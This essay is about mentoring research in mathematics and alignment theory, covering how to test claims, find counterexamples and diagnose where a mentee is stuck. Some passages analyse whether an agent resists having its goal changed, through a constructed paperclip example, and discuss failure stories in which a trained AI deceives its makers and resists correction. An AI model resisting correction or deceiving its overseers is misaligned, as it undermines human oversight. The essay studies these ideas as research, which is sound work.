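In *My supervillain origin story*, Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who now works on AI, describes what happened when he skipped this test. As a graduate student he wanted to have big ideas and avoided the calculations his adviser recommended. For each group of a certain kind, the adviser had discovered a category, a mathematical structure made of objects and the maps between them. Vaintrob defined another category differently and tried to prove that the two were equivalent. His adviser was sceptical but let him try.

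He spent a year and a half on the claim, and it was false. It failed even for GL₂, but that case was hard, and he would have had to look for a contradiction on purpose to find one. Instead he alternated between searching for a proof and thinking about what would follow from the claim.

During this time Vaintrob attended a seminar that Pavel Etingof helped organise. At almost every talk Etingof asked, "can we check this for GL₂?", and then worked through the case on the blackboard. Often this made the rest of the talk unnecessary, because whatever was difficult about the general result already appeared in GL₂. Vaintrob admired the habit but thought of himself as someone who worked with ideas, not examples.

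If a claim fails in the smallest interesting case, it is false as stated. If the mentee cares about that case, they have to give up the claim or weaken it. If they don't, they have probably left out a condition or defined a term too broadly. If the claim holds in that case, the reason it holds may suggest a general proof. If nobody can work out what the claim implies for that case, the definitions are not yet precise enough for a proof.

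An agent with only one available action is usually too simple for testing a claim about agents, because it has nothing to choose. Turner and colleagues use a better-sized example, comparing a dead end with a choice of two places to settle. Gillen and Harwood also started too small when they tested two-valued variables.

### Searching for counterexamples by computer

A computer can try far more cases than a person, but this can refute a claim only if the claim is definite enough to fail in a single case. One example could refute the resampling lemma because the lemma specified a factor of nine. No single example could have refuted a claim that the error grows by at most some constant factor, because one could always choose a larger constant.

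Suppose n different whole numbers between 1 and N are chosen so that no two selections from them have the same sum. In 1931, Erdős conjectured that N must then be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, whatever n is. For the set 1, 2, 4 and 8, the ratio N/2ⁿ is 8/16, or 0.5, and for 3, 5, 6 and 7 it is 7/16, or about 0.44. Mathematicians eventually got the ratio down to about 0.22, but no single set could refute the conjecture, because a smaller fraction might still work. GPT-6 Astra refuted it by proving that sets exist for which the ratio is as small as one likes.

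Before searching for a counterexample, a mentee should replace "some constant" in the claim with a number. If each new number also turns out to have a counterexample, the claim may be false. A search that finds nothing is evidence for the claim only to the extent that it could have found a counterexample. A search can also find a counterexample that looks like a rounding error, as happened with the resampling lemma.

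### Trying to prove the opposite

Here the mentee assumes the claim is false and tries to disprove it. A counterexample to the earlier claim that every bounded sequence that never decreases converges would have to rise by at least some fixed amount, say 0.01, infinitely many times. But if the upper bound is 5 above the starting point, the sequence can rise by that much at most 500 times.

The attempt to refute the claim failed because the terms of the sequence must eventually stay as close together as one likes. That fact is most of a proof. The remaining step is to show that there is a number for the terms to approach. Such a number always exists among the real numbers but not always among the fractions, so the failed attempt also exposed the missing condition.

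If the opposite of a claim is provable, the claim is false. If the attempt to prove the opposite keeps failing at the same place, whatever blocks it may be the lemma that the original proof lacked. If both the claim and its opposite seem provable, some term probably has two meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an Erdős problem about the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of whole numbers in the set. An AI agent refuted one part of the problem on one reading of "density" and proved it on another. That part is still open on a third reading.

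This test can be harder than the original problem, because the opposite of "such an object exists" is a statement about every possible object. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph (a network of points and lines) could need infinitely many colours to give linked points different colours, even if each finite part could very nearly be coloured with two. To refute this, GPT-6 Astra had to prove that three colours are enough for every graph whose finite parts are close enough to two-colourable. It succeeded in all six attempts.

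It is also hard to attack one's own idea wholeheartedly. *To prove a mathematical result, you need two people* recommends having one person generate and another refute, partly because someone who does both has to repair whatever they break. Someone working alone can draft the proof one day and reread it the next on the assumption that it contains a serious mistake. The refuter should also try odd, degenerate cases. A generator who objects that such a case misses the point can write a better conjecture.

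### Dropping one assumption at a time

If the claim becomes false without an assumption, a correct proof has to use that assumption. Without "bounded", the claim about sequences fails for 1, 2, 3, …, and without "never decreases" it fails for 0, 1, 0, 1, …. A proof that never uses one of these conditions must contain an error, even if nobody has found it. If the claim is still true without the assumption, the theorem is more general than the mentee thought. If only the proof fails without it, the method may be too weak.

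Unwritten assumptions are harder to drop because one has to notice them first. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report a failed proof by one version of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics system. The proof relied on the claim that if a symmetry swaps the points of a shape in pairs, leaving none in place, the shape's Euler characteristic is even. The Euler characteristic generalises V − E + F, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces. The claim holds for a shape with finitely many pieces, since with suitably chosen pieces the symmetry also pairs off the vertices, the edges and the faces, so V, E and F are all even. But some shapes with infinitely many pieces also have an Euler characteristic, and one can't count their pieces in pairs, so the proof needed a finiteness condition that it lacked.

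### Asking whether the method proves too much

The last test is to apply the same argument to something known to be false. A student who tries to prove the claim about sequences by showing that the steps shrink to zero could use the same argument to conclude that 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has a finite total. The steps shrink to zero there too, but the running total passes 10 after 12,367 terms and eventually passes every number. Similarly, the earlier argument that agents with goals will act to stay switched on would imply that a chess program tries to prevent anyone from unplugging it, which it does not.

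If the method proves something false, at least one of its steps is invalid, and the false case helps to find the error. This failure doesn't count against the original claim, because an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. The test is also worth running when a proof seems to have succeeded. *Rationality advice from Terry Tao* passes on the mathematician Terence Tao's suggestion to examine a solution more sceptically if the problem unexpectedly solved itself and one can't quite see why.

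### How a method turns out to depend on a property

In research, these tests are usually spread over years. Tao has described how people tend to solve major problems. They solve a simple case with some method, try the method on the full problem and fail, but extend it to a few more cases. Eventually they realise that the method relies on a property P that all these cases share. They conjecture that P is always true, and then find counterexamples.

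A counterexample to P shows that the method needs P, but the original problem may still have the same answer for that counterexample. In Tao's account, the researchers therefore take the simplest counterexample to P and try to solve the original problem for it another way, while also checking whether the old method can work without P. If they trace several of the method's failures to P, they stop adapting the method. They may then notice that their simple case resembles a solved problem in another field and borrow the method used there.

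Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula requires that the solid can be flattened once a face is removed. A picture frame can't be, but you have to count its corners, edges and faces to find out that the formula also fails for it. A mentee who knows which property their method needs can look for the simplest case without it and check whether the claim is true there. If it is, they need a better method, and if not, the claim needs another condition.

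### A refutation that missed a condition

After spending a year and a half on a false claim, Vaintrob trained himself to look for the case that breaks an idea. He thinks he sometimes overdoes this with other people's ideas, as with a paper on "leap complexity" that his colleague Kaarel Hänni was enthusiastic about. Leap complexity measures how hard a function is for a neural network to learn. Roughly, it is the largest number of new inputs that the network has to discover at once. Vaintrob found the paper's assumptions too restrictive, and then noticed that a simple symmetry argument seemed to give counterexamples to its main result.

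Vaintrob suspected at first that he had misunderstood the paper, because its authors were respected researchers. He and Hänni worked through examples and agreed that the counterexamples were real. They were halfway through a polite email to the authors when they looked at the paper again and found the same counterexample near the end, with an explanation that an earlier assumption excluded it. Vaintrob calls the assumption a bit sneakily hidden. A reader who commented on his story had also found what looked like a solid counterexample, and asked which assumption ruled it out.

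The two had tested the general result as they remembered it and had not followed their example through the proof. If they had looked for the step or condition that the example broke, they would probably have found the assumption. The authors had stated that assumption in advance and said what would go wrong without it, so they were not monster-barring.

AI checkers can make the same mistake. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a problem about certain symmetry groups, which specialists conventionally assume are groups of matrices. Not all such groups are, so an AI checker that doesn't account for this convention can easily report a flaw that isn't there. The paper's checker was run three times on a sound proof and failed to validate it each time.

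### When to keep going

Vaintrob came to appreciate the leap complexity paper, which influenced his later research. He points out that if its authors had given up when they noticed the counterexamples, they would never have written it. He now thinks some research is "usefully wrong", and that a sceptic who is right about a flaw can still interrupt a line of thought that would have corrected itself.

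Persistence is easiest to justify if each failure changes the next attempt, for example by adding a condition or ruling out a method. Ten attempts that stop at the same unexamined step are much less promising. Time spent is a poor guide on its own. If a novice with a miss rate of 80% failed in five independent attempts, a 70% belief would fall to 43%. But five versions of one idea are not independent, and may be hardly more informative than a single attempt. Vaintrob's year and a half lacked a serious attempt to show that he was wrong.

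One commenter on his story, who has supervised students, partly blames the adviser for not noticing that the basic checks were missing. In the commenter's experience, students tend to arrive either good at details or keen on big ideas, and need to learn the other. Someone who only works out examples can also waste years by missing a general result that would have made most of those examples unnecessary.

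Continuing is also more reasonable when the work will be worth something even if the claim is false. Vaintrob knew he could translate one of his categories into the other, and only the claim that this translation was an equivalence was wrong. The translation was enough to prove a new result, which became part of his thesis. Mathematicians working on the 1931 conjecture had likewise proved that N is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ/√n, and this weaker bound still holds.

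## How a mentor reads the point where a mentee is stuck

A stuck mentee often doesn't know which of these tests to run, because choosing one means guessing what is wrong. A mentor can base that guess on how the mentee is stuck. The failed proofs described so far suggest five patterns to look for, all of them rules of thumb. Each also has a more ordinary explanation, such as a missing technique, which the mentor should check before concluding that the mentee is confused about agents or goals.

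### Five ways of being stuck

Some mentees can talk about a claim for an hour without being able to state it. The mentor can ask them to finish a sentence that begins "For every agent that …", or to describe a case that would prove them wrong. In *How To Choose A Subproblem*, a researcher who mentors juniors at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, warns about problems that take several sentences to describe. Such a problem may be several problems, or the mentee may not know the definitions that would shorten the description. A vague problem is worse, because anyone who offers to help may end up working on a different one. But a mentee who can't state a claim in the second week may be doing what the job requires. Dovetail tells applicants that almost all its ideas are "pre-mathematical", and that the first part of a project is to find a suitable formalism.

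A mentor who insists on a formal statement too early may get a bad one. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Adam Shimi (2021) describes his own temptation to formalize too early. He came to alignment from theoretical computer science, and when an informal argument failed, he felt a strong urge to go back to equations. He would write down a makeshift definition and start exploring its properties, too relieved to check whether it still matched the idea he cared about. He did this with goal-directedness until Wentworth pointed it out. He had also written a post arguing that he could clarify goal-directedness without looking at what people wanted to use the concept for, which he later decided was wrong too. But he thinks people from philosophy and most social sciences should build more mathematical models. The advice to "write it down formally" may therefore help or harm a mentee, depending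 on what they tend to do without it.

Other mentees have a definition but can't apply it. Someone who has defined "goal-directed" may be unable to say whether a thermostat qualifies. The mentor can pick one particular thermostat and ask what the mentee would measure or calculate first. If the answer contains another undefined word, such as "tries", the definition isn't finished. But the calculation may simply be hard. Turner and colleagues' measure of power gives 2/3 for an agent that can choose the better of two places to settle, because 2/3 is the average of the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1. A mentee who can't get this figure may understand power perfectly well and have forgotten some probability. The mentor can supply the 2/3 and ask what a third place to settle would do. A mentee who says at once that the figure should rise, and can say why, has the concept. (It rises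 to 3/4.)

One example is rarely enough to clarify a concept. A commenter on Shimi's post expects to need at least three uses for the concept, and looks for ones that feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same thing. For "goal-directed", these might be a thermostat, a chess program and a company.

A third pattern is the step that a mentee calls obvious but can't write out. Cauchy would probably have said this about his assumption that the same number of terms is enough at every nearby point. The mentor can ask which earlier lines the step follows from. If the mentee doesn't know, the mentor can offer to grant the step if the mentee says exactly what they want granted. Some mentees will answer with a precise statement that turns out to be in a textbook, and they only need to look it up. Others will give one version, notice that it doesn't help with the next line,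 and then give a different one, probably because they don't yet know what they are assuming.

Sometimes the proof survives, but only because the mentee keeps adding assumptions. The mentor can point to the newest assumption and ask which line of the proof fails without it. A mentee who is repairing the proof properly will be able to name the line, while one who names a counterexample instead is probably just excluding exceptions, as Beta did with polyhedra. The mentor can also ask for an example of an agent that meets all the conditions, since there may no longer be one. A deadline may also lead a mentee to shrink the claim until there is something to hand in. Dovetail, for example, asks its fellows for a write-up after ten weeks, while acknowledging that results usually take longer. A mentor can ease this pressure by agreeing to accept a good account of a failure.

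Finally, the proof may be suspiciously easy. Suppose a mentee says that an agent has a goal if it acts to bring something about, whatever anybody does to it. It follows in one line that such an agent resists attempts to change its goal, because "whatever anybody does to it" already includes those attempts. The mentor can ask which line a sceptic would reject. If it is only the definition, the mentee has moved the whole dispute there. But a good definition can also make a proof short. Shimi observes that most of the successful formal work of this kind in alignment has needed only basic objects such as graphs and probability distributions. He worries that newcomers come to believe they need the tools to tackle the most general questions, when fairly simple undergraduate mathematics is enough.

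### Does an agent resist having its goal changed?

The following example is constructed. A mentee wants to prove that an agent with a goal will resist having that goal changed, and brings this argument:

1. An agent with a goal chooses the future in which its goal is best satisfied.
2. If somebody changes the agent's goal, the agent stops working towards it.
3. So its goal is less well satisfied if somebody changes it, and the agent resists.

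The mentee thinks the third line of the proof is obvious, but has spent two days failing to write it as an inequality. The mentor asks for an example of a specific agent. The mentee chooses one that makes paperclips, and supposes someone offers to make it want stamps instead.

"What does the world contain in the end if the agent keeps its goal, and what if the goal changes?" The mentee can answer this much without difficulty. If the agent keeps its goal, the mentee decides, the world ends up with 100 paperclips and no stamps. If the goal changes, it ends up with 20 paperclips, made before the change, and 100 stamps.

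The mentee is asked how well the agent's goal is satisfied in the second future, and says 20, since there are 20 paperclips. Then the mentee hesitates, because the agent at the end of that future wants stamps and has 100 of them, so the answer might be 100.

The mentor could now explain the problem in a sentence. It is better to say, "Go through your proof and replace 'its goal' with the name of a goal every time." The mentee can do this for the first line and gets stuck on the third, where either "paperclips" or "whatever the agent wants by then" would fit. The argument has used "goal" in two senses, and they give different results:

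| | Goal stays the same | Goal changes to stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips at the end | 100 | 20 |
| Stamps at the end | 0 | 100 |
| Score by the agent's present goal | 100 | 20 |
| Score by whatever goal the agent then has | 100 | 100 |

If the agent judges both futures by its present goal, it prefers to keep that goal, by 100 to 20. If it values satisfying whatever goal it has at the time, both futures score the same and it has no reason to resist the change. The mentee couldn't write the inequality because it holds in the third row of the table and fails in the fourth.

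When asked which of these they meant in the first line, mentees may not know, and a more extreme case can help them decide. The mentor asks what the agent would do if somebody offered it a goal so easy that it would score 1,000. An agent that values satisfying whatever goal it has will accept, then look for even easier goals. Many people will say that this isn't what they meant by having a goal. This reading of the first line also requires a way to compare paperclips with stamps. If the agent counts its stamps in sheets of ten, it scores 10 instead of 100 after the change, so it resists the change after all.

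If the mentee settles on the present goal, the mentor can then ask whether the agent always resists a change to it. It doesn't if resisting uses up 80 paperclips or more, or if the new goal happens to serve the old one. For example, an agent that came to want money might make 150 paperclips to sell, so an agent that wants paperclips should welcome that change. The repaired claim, which is modest but unambiguous, is that an agent resists a change when it can and when resisting leaves more of what it now wants than the change would.

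The mentee may only have been careless with notation, always meaning the present goal but never writing a subscript. The answer to the second question is the best evidence of whether this is so. A mentee who says 20 and can explain why the later agent's satisfaction doesn't count needs only five minutes to tidy the notation. One who goes back and forth between 20 and 100 has learned something about the concept. A mentor who draws the table first loses this evidence.

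### Proposing an idea and trying to break it

Experienced theorists question their own ideas in a similar way. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI system and trying to tell a plausible story in which that system ends up deceiving people and resisting correction. Where he gets stuck determines what he does next. If he can't think of a failure story, he makes the training method more detailed, because a detailed method is easier to break. If every method seems to fail and he has no new ideas, he makes the failure stories more detailed to check whether they make sense.

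One of Christiano's examples shows why the failure stories need checking too. It concerns imitative generalization, a method that searches for a description of the world that a person can understand and use to predict what some cameras will record. The hope is that the person could also use the description to tell if anyone had tampered with the cameras. In his failure story, the AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads the recording off the simulated computer that stores it. A person with that description could predict the recording, but nothing in the description would connect the atoms to tampering.

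The story was impossible, because the computer that runs the simulation is part of the world and can't simulate everything in such detail. But Christiano found that a more realistic story leads to the same difficulty, since the AI only needs to use concepts that are somewhat lower-level than ours, or just unfamiliar. A mentee can treat a mentor's counterexample the same way, first looking for a contradiction in it and then checking whether a repaired version raises the same problem.

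Christiano also adds assumptions, but deliberately. When a failure story contradicts something he is willing to assume about the world, he states the assumption and discards the stories it rules out. Anyone can then see what the assumption is for and argue about whether it is true.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is convincing enough to make him look for a new method. Christiano answered that he considers a story plausible until shown otherwise. That low bar suits someone who wants a method that works even in the worst case, but it would probably discourage a junior researcher, whose new ideas could be rejected daily. Demski's Builder/Breaker exercise is more flexible because the Builder can argue just that a plan will probably work, and an improbable counterexample then counts for less.

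Demski thinks of the Builder and the Breaker as colleagues who guard against opposite mistakes, accepting a bad plan and rejecting a good one. A helpful Breaker looks for a counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. Demski takes a small technical objection to a rough sketch as a good sign, since it suggests that the sketch is plausible and needs more detail before anyone can judge it. He also suggests paying attention to words that cause trouble in game after game, such as "agent" or "values". A mentor who keeps notes on where a mentee gets stuck over several weeks can look for such words too. One vague line may be an accident, but if the mentee gets stuck on "its goal" in four proofs in a row, technique is unlikely to be the problem.

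Whoever breaks an idea should say precisely why it fails, as in the bounded sequences example. A criticism such as "Your third line uses the new goal to score a choice that the old goal made" may be wrong, but the mentee can check it. Benson-Tilsen advises alignment researchers to go further and generalize boldly from each failure, for instance to "no proposal can work unless it does X". They should then try to refute the generalization as hard as they tried to refute the proposal. He recommends that beginners break about five complete proposals for safe AI before doing much else.

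Pressing for precision can show that a disagreement is partly about a word. Christiano originally called an AI that deceives its makers "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". One commenter found this bizarre because they expected optimizing for almost anything to produce such an AI by default. Christiano replied that carelessly written software may also, by default, let a compressed file make the computer that opens it record every keystroke and send it to a stranger, yet a programmer ought to be able to rule that out. He had used "strange" to mean something like "so different from what we want that we should be able to avoid it", but the commenter had taken it to mean "unlikely".

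Another commenter then asked whether it would be equally strange for an AI to break laws, or to think about politics if its makers didn't want it to. A mentor would ask the same kind of questions to test a definition. Christiano said that law-breaking in general seemed hard to prevent, though some grossly negligent kinds were strange in his sense. He rewrote the sentence, but he and his critics still disagreed about how hard the problem is.

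### When the mentor can't follow the mathematics

Asking about a single line takes little time, but the mentor has to know which line matters. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* explains why Altair could not follow all four of his fellows' projects. He let the fellows choose whatever interested them most, and the projects they chose were unrelated. They collaborated less as a result, and he thinks he was less useful to them because their work was harder to follow. The weekly group meetings were mostly check-ins, without enough detail for everyone to understand each other's work. He now thinks some fellows would have been just as happy with a project closer to someone else's, and he wishes he had asked them to present their work to each other after a few weeks.

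The choice of fellows matters too. Altair had 14 applications, interviewed four people and took three, along with someone he had worked with before. He turned down some applicants whose mathematics was too advanced for him to help them.

Altair encourages fellows to write explanations of other people's research, partly because this shows them exactly where their understanding stops. An explanation also helps a mentor who can't follow the original paper, because they can often spot the sentence where the writing becomes vague. Altair acknowledges that good explanations take a long time and may delay new results.

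Dovetail later changed some of this in its 2025 call for fellows, which offered two leaders for four to six people, regular one-to-one meetings, and two to five meetings a week. People who work better without meetings could have fewer. Dovetail also estimated that getting up to speed takes about six weeks, half the three months Altair had reported. Neither document contains evidence on whether closer supervision helped anyone diagnose a failed proof.

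Koberda (2026) argues in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that nobody can reliably tell a conceptual obstacle from a technical one without substantial technical competence in the field. If so, a mentor like Altair can only partly diagnose why a mentee is stuck. Someone with little mathematics can notice that "its goal" has two meanings, or that an assumption isn't tied to any line of the proof. But they can't tell whether the step the mentee wants granted is a textbook fact or a restatement of the theorem. Such a mentor should get the mentee to write the step down as a separate statement, then show it to someone who knows the field.

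### How mentors misread a stuck mentee

A mentor interested in concepts will tend to find conceptual confusion, but mentees can be stuck for other reasons. In *How To Choose A Subproblem*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that the biggest weakness he has noticed in junior researchers is their strategy for solving problems. They may have olympiad medals and excellent marks, but they have never worked on anything that took more than ten hours. They would race through 400 one-hour problems but get nowhere with one 400-hour problem, because they don't know how to cut a smaller problem out of it. Asking such a mentee what they really mean by "agent" could waste a month when they need a piece of the problem that they can finish within a week.

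A simple check is to ask what the mentee plans to try next. According to the same essay, the first thing to look at when judging whether somebody can solve a problem is how complete their best plan is, and the second is how many plans they have. A mentee with a clear claim but no plan probably needs help with strategy. One with several plans, each for a slightly different claim, may not have settled on what to prove.

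Mistaking confusion for weak technique is worse than the reverse. A mentor who wrongly suspects confusion wastes some of the mentee's time and may lower their confidence. If the mentor wrongly suspects weak technique and supplies a clever lemma, the mentee may end up with a valid proof of something they didn't mean, and nothing will prompt either of them to look again. But technique is usually quicker to check, so it makes sense to start there and then return to the meaning of the terms, even if the technique works.

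Mentors also impose their own concepts. In the paperclip example, a mentor who has read a lot about AI risk may assume that an agent judges the future by its present goal, and "correct" the mentee's proof to match. The mentee will probably agree, since the mentor is the expert. But the mentee may have been interested in agents that expect their goals to develop, as a student may choose a university expecting to leave it with different ambitions. In that case, the correction steers the mentee away from a different project that might have been a good one.

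Benson-Tilsen tries to avoid this by giving very motivated mentees advice that is firm but as abstract as possible. A climbing coach working this way would suggest trying a wider variety of methods rather than say where to put a foot. Benson-Tilsen also warns against telling a mentee to trust a particular person on an important question, because what the mentee really learns is to trust someone. This approach leaves mentees free to find ways of thinking that the mentor doesn't have. However, "try more different things" doesn't much help somebody who needs the triangle inequality, and Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't know how successful his mentoring has been. "Replace 'its goal' with the name of a goal" seems a good compromise, since it tells the mentee exactly what to do without saying what they will find.

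A related mistake is supplying the repair too soon. Once the mentor has said "You need to distinguish the present goal from the later one", the mentee can repeat the distinction even if they couldn't have found it themselves or can't use it elsewhere. How long a mentor should wait is partly a question for experiments on learning. A mentor who has already given the answer can still test the mentee's understanding by changing the problem. In the paperclip example, the mentor might ask whether the agent would resist a change to its beliefs instead of its goal.

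Mentees also hide where they are stuck. *How To Choose A Subproblem* notes that many people find it hard to admit weakness to an adviser, and that beginners hate the thought of their first project failing. Its author says he might have spent his time at graduate school on a bad problem if he hadn't happened to talk to a postdoc about it. The mentor may therefore see only the polished parts of a proof and not notice that nobody has tried the basic checks, as perhaps happened with Vaintrob's adviser. Asking to see the worst page of a mentee's notes can help, as can arranging regular conversations with someone who doesn't write their references.

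### When an AI system wrote the attempt

This approach assumes that a proof shows what the mentee was thinking. Koberda points out that a finished proof is no longer reliable evidence of that, since a reader can't tell how much of the reasoning is the presenter's own. Alignment mentoring already has such cases. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) came out of MATS, a programme that pairs junior alignment researchers with mentors, and its author discloses that the mathematics relied on substantial help from AI.

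If a system wrote the proof, a mistake in its twelfth line may reveal nothing about the mentee's idea of a goal. The mentee's request is more informative. Suppose our mentee had asked a capable system to prove that agents resist changes to their goals. The system might have scored both futures by the present goal without stating this choice, and returned a short, correct proof. The mentee would not have got stuck on the third line or found out that the word had two meanings. The mentor should therefore read the request before the proof, and ask whether the proof's definitions are the ones the mentee had in mind.

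The mentor can then question the mentee about the proof. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, proposes oral examination questions that suit this purpose. The examiner asks where exactly the proof uses a certain hypothesis, what example shows that the hypothesis is necessary, which lemma is central to the argument, and why this is the right definition. The examiner may also ask the student to explain the same idea in different notation or in a picture. Glickenstein designed the questions for graduate students in general, whether or not they used AI. A mentee who answers them well understands the argument, and the mentor can discuss its weak points with them as if they had written it. If the mentee can't say where a hypothesis matters, the mentor has found a stuck point that wasn't visible in the proof.

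Finding the mistake in a bad AI proof is a separate task, and it is hard for beginners. Koberda observes that a person may need very little expertise to get a subtly wrong argument from an AI system, but years of training to see what is wrong with it. In *All Quiet on the AI Front*, Defant, Hodges and Kravitz (2026) make a similar point from their experience helping to mentor ten undergraduates, who spent nine weeks on research problems in Duluth, Minnesota. They write that an expert might go almost straight to the gap in an AI proof, while a novice could spend a week checking technical details before finding it.

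Other models can help with the search. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them to find what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. Their objections often save him time. He doesn't count their agreement as a vote, because the models' errors are not independent.

Defant and colleagues found that students in Duluth who relied on AI for background knowledge could get in over their heads, which made it harder for mentors to notice who needed support or had too ambitious a project. Some students asked AI systems how difficult a problem was and gave up too early because of the answer. Others put a lot of work into unpromising conjectures that a system had suggested. Some revised their papers by making whatever changes an AI recommended until it reported no more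 errors, which could leave a mentor with a clean draft and no idea what its author had found difficult.

The mentors encouraged students to use AI freely for finding papers, writing code and generating examples, but suggested about a day of solid thinking before asking it to help solve a problem. They told students that being stuck is an important part of research, because insights most often come from pushing against a difficult step. The day of thinking also helps an alignment mentor, because notes written before the mentee saw any AI proof show where they stopped and what they had tried. The mentor can compare these notes with the AI's proof and ask about the first line that the mentee would not have written.

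The Duluth mentors also used an AI editor, built with Claude, that listed problems in a student's draft without fixing them. One of its four reports covered the correctness of the mathematics, and at least once it found a gap that might have taken a human reader several weeks to find. A mentee's first draft of a proof could go through the same kind of check. The mentee would see from the list which lines to look at, and the mentor could learn a good deal from how the mentee responded to each item.

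Reading proofs may also be worse practice than writing them. The AIXI Labs post *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* raises this worry about both its author and the research fellows at the lab, a small group that studies the mathematics of AI safety. The post also suggests that a machine that answered yes or no to every existing conjecture would not speed up the work much, because the ideas for the next conjectures come from the proofs and the intuitions behind them.

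One remedy is to choose a problem whose solution the mentor already has. Before the summer, Defant and colleagues gave 20 candidate problems to ChatGPT 5.4 Pro, which settled eight of them with little prompting. They discarded every problem on which it had made substantial progress, because they thought students would experience research more authentically, and learn more independence, by working on problems that nobody had solved. They later regretted discarding them so quickly. One of these problems would suit a mentor who wants to practise reading stuck points. A mentor who has the solution knows where the difficult step is, and can tell whether the mentee has reached it or is stuck on something that isn't part of the solution.

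## What studies of students and mathematicians show about being stuck

Mentors who interpret a stuck point are guessing what somebody was thinking. Education researchers have long made similar guesses about university students, and a few have checked whether they were right. They have had many struggling students to study. *What is proof and what is its role in mathematics?*, an overview from the Mathematical Association of America, cites several studies in which many students finished proof-based courses unable to prove anything beyond trivial statements.

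### Missing concepts or missing strategy

*Making the Transition to Formal Proof* (Moore, 1994) describes a course at the University of Georgia that taught students to write proofs. Moore observed the class every day, and tutored and interviewed five of its 16 students. Five of the seven sources of difficulty he lists concern the students' grasp of concepts.

Some students couldn't state the definitions. Just before a test, two couldn't define "relation", though the class had worked on relations every day for more than a week. Others had a good mental picture but couldn't put it into words. Vicki, who took an earlier run of the course, lost six exam points because she couldn't write the definition of the union of a family of sets. When Moore asked her what the union of ten sets contains, she correctly said everything that is in any of the ten. She thought it unfair to lose points over notation.

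A student called Linda had a different problem. She knew what it means for a function to be one-to-one (it never sends two different inputs to the same output) and could give examples of functions that are and aren't. But she couldn't say how to prove that a particular function was one-to-one, even after Moore led her to a more convenient form of the definition.

Linda's trouble resembles what Keith Weber described in 2001. He compared undergraduates who had completed a course in abstract algebra with doctoral students in the subject, and found the doctoral students better at using "strategic knowledge". Melhuish, Larsen and Cook (2019), in *When students prove a theorem without explicitly using a necessary condition*, explain that he meant rules of thumb for recalling useful actions and choosing between them. Suppose the question is whether the whole numbers, including the negative ones,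 have the same structure under addition as the fractions. Someone who thinks only of the definition of "same structure" may try to match the two sets up, and keep failing. A more experienced person may know the same facts, but thinks to look for a property that one set has and the other lacks. Adding or subtracting 1s gives every whole number, but no single fraction generates all the others in this way, because repeatedly adding or subtracting it never gives half of it.

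A student who lacks the concept needs examples, while one who lacks strategy needs to ask what the conclusion requires. Moore reports a case where he couldn't tell which problem the students had. An exam asked them to prove that if applying g and then f is one-to-one, then g is one-to-one. The proof starts by supposing that g(x) = g(y). Applying f to both sides gives f(g(x)) = f(g(y)), so x = y. All but one student started instead from the assumption that the combined function is one-to-one. Moore writes that they may not have known how to show that a function is one-to-one, or that the assumption may have confused them about where to begin.

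Moore also noticed that students who were stuck at the beginning could often finish once he helped them start. This suggests they lacked a strategy, but his help may also have supplied a definition they were missing. He was developing a theory from his observations and did not test which explanation was right.

### Giving students a false version of the claim

Melhuish and colleagues did set up such a test, for a similar mistake. Their students worked with groups, which are sets with an operation such as addition or multiplication. A group is commutative if order doesn't matter, so that ab = ba. An isomorphism φ from a group G to a group H pairs each element of G with a different element of H, leaves none of H out, and preserves the operation, so that φ(ab) = φ(a)φ(b). The students had to show that if there is an isomorphism from G to H and G is commutative, H is too.

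Many took two elements a and b of G and wrote

φ(a)φ(b) = φ(ab) = φ(ba) = φ(b)φ(a).

Every step is correct, but the argument covers only the elements of H that φ reaches. The proof must also state that φ reaches all of them. When Melhuish and colleagues pointed this out in their own classes, some students replied that they had known it all along. Alpha gives the same defence in Lakatos's classroom, and in both cases it is hard to check afterwards whether the claim is true.

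So they gave 32 students the true claim and 33 students a false one, in which φ never sends two elements to the same element of H but may not reach all of H. Students who had relied on the missing condition without stating it should notice its absence. Only three of the 33 said the claim was false, and only one of them justified the answer. In one simple counterexample, the first group has a single element, so it is commutative, and φ sends that element to the identity matrix in GL₂, a group that is not commutative.

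The survey included all the definitions, so forgetting them can't explain the result. Success was strongly associated with where a student started. Of the 25 students who wrote out an argument for the true claim, 16 began with elements of G, and two of these produced a valid proof. Nine began with elements of H, and seven succeeded. The students chose their own starting points, so the better students may have been more likely to choose well. All 65 came from three classes at one American university, and the proportions may well differ elsewhere.

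So dropping an assumption can test a mentee as well as a proof. A mentor can delete the assumption from the claim and ask for a proof of the new version. If the mentee gives the same proof, they were not relying on the assumption.

### Two reasons for the same first line

Melhuish and colleagues later interviewed nine of the students. They describe in detail two who had been given the false claim and had started with elements of G. Rebecca thought of a function as carrying things from G to H, so she started in G. When the interviewer suggested starting in H, she thought she would need a second function to undo the first. Jessica didn't mention functions. She had learned from a tutor and from her instructor's office hours to begin every proof with the assumptions, a habit she called "a bit robotic".

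A mentor could not have guessed this from the two written proofs alone. Rebecca needs to look at a function that misses part of its target, but that might not help Jessica, who needs to learn that the conclusion determines which elements a proof has to start from.

The interviewer then asked Rebecca whether her argument meant that all of H was commutative. She answered straight away that H might contain elements that φ misses, and that these need not commute. But she couldn't see how to use this in a proof. Melhuish and colleagues conclude that such students probably have the knowledge for a valid approach but no reason to try one. Rebecca's quick answer supports this because it shows that she could use the fact once somebody drew her attention to it, though the interviewer's question had pointed almost directly at the gap.

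Something similar happened in a 2003 study by Annie and John Selden. Eight undergraduates judged whether several arguments were valid proofs of one claim. At first they did no better than chance, but they improved as the interviewer's questions made them reflect. So a mentor who asks good questions is teaching as well as diagnosing, and should write down the mentee's first answer before asking anything else.

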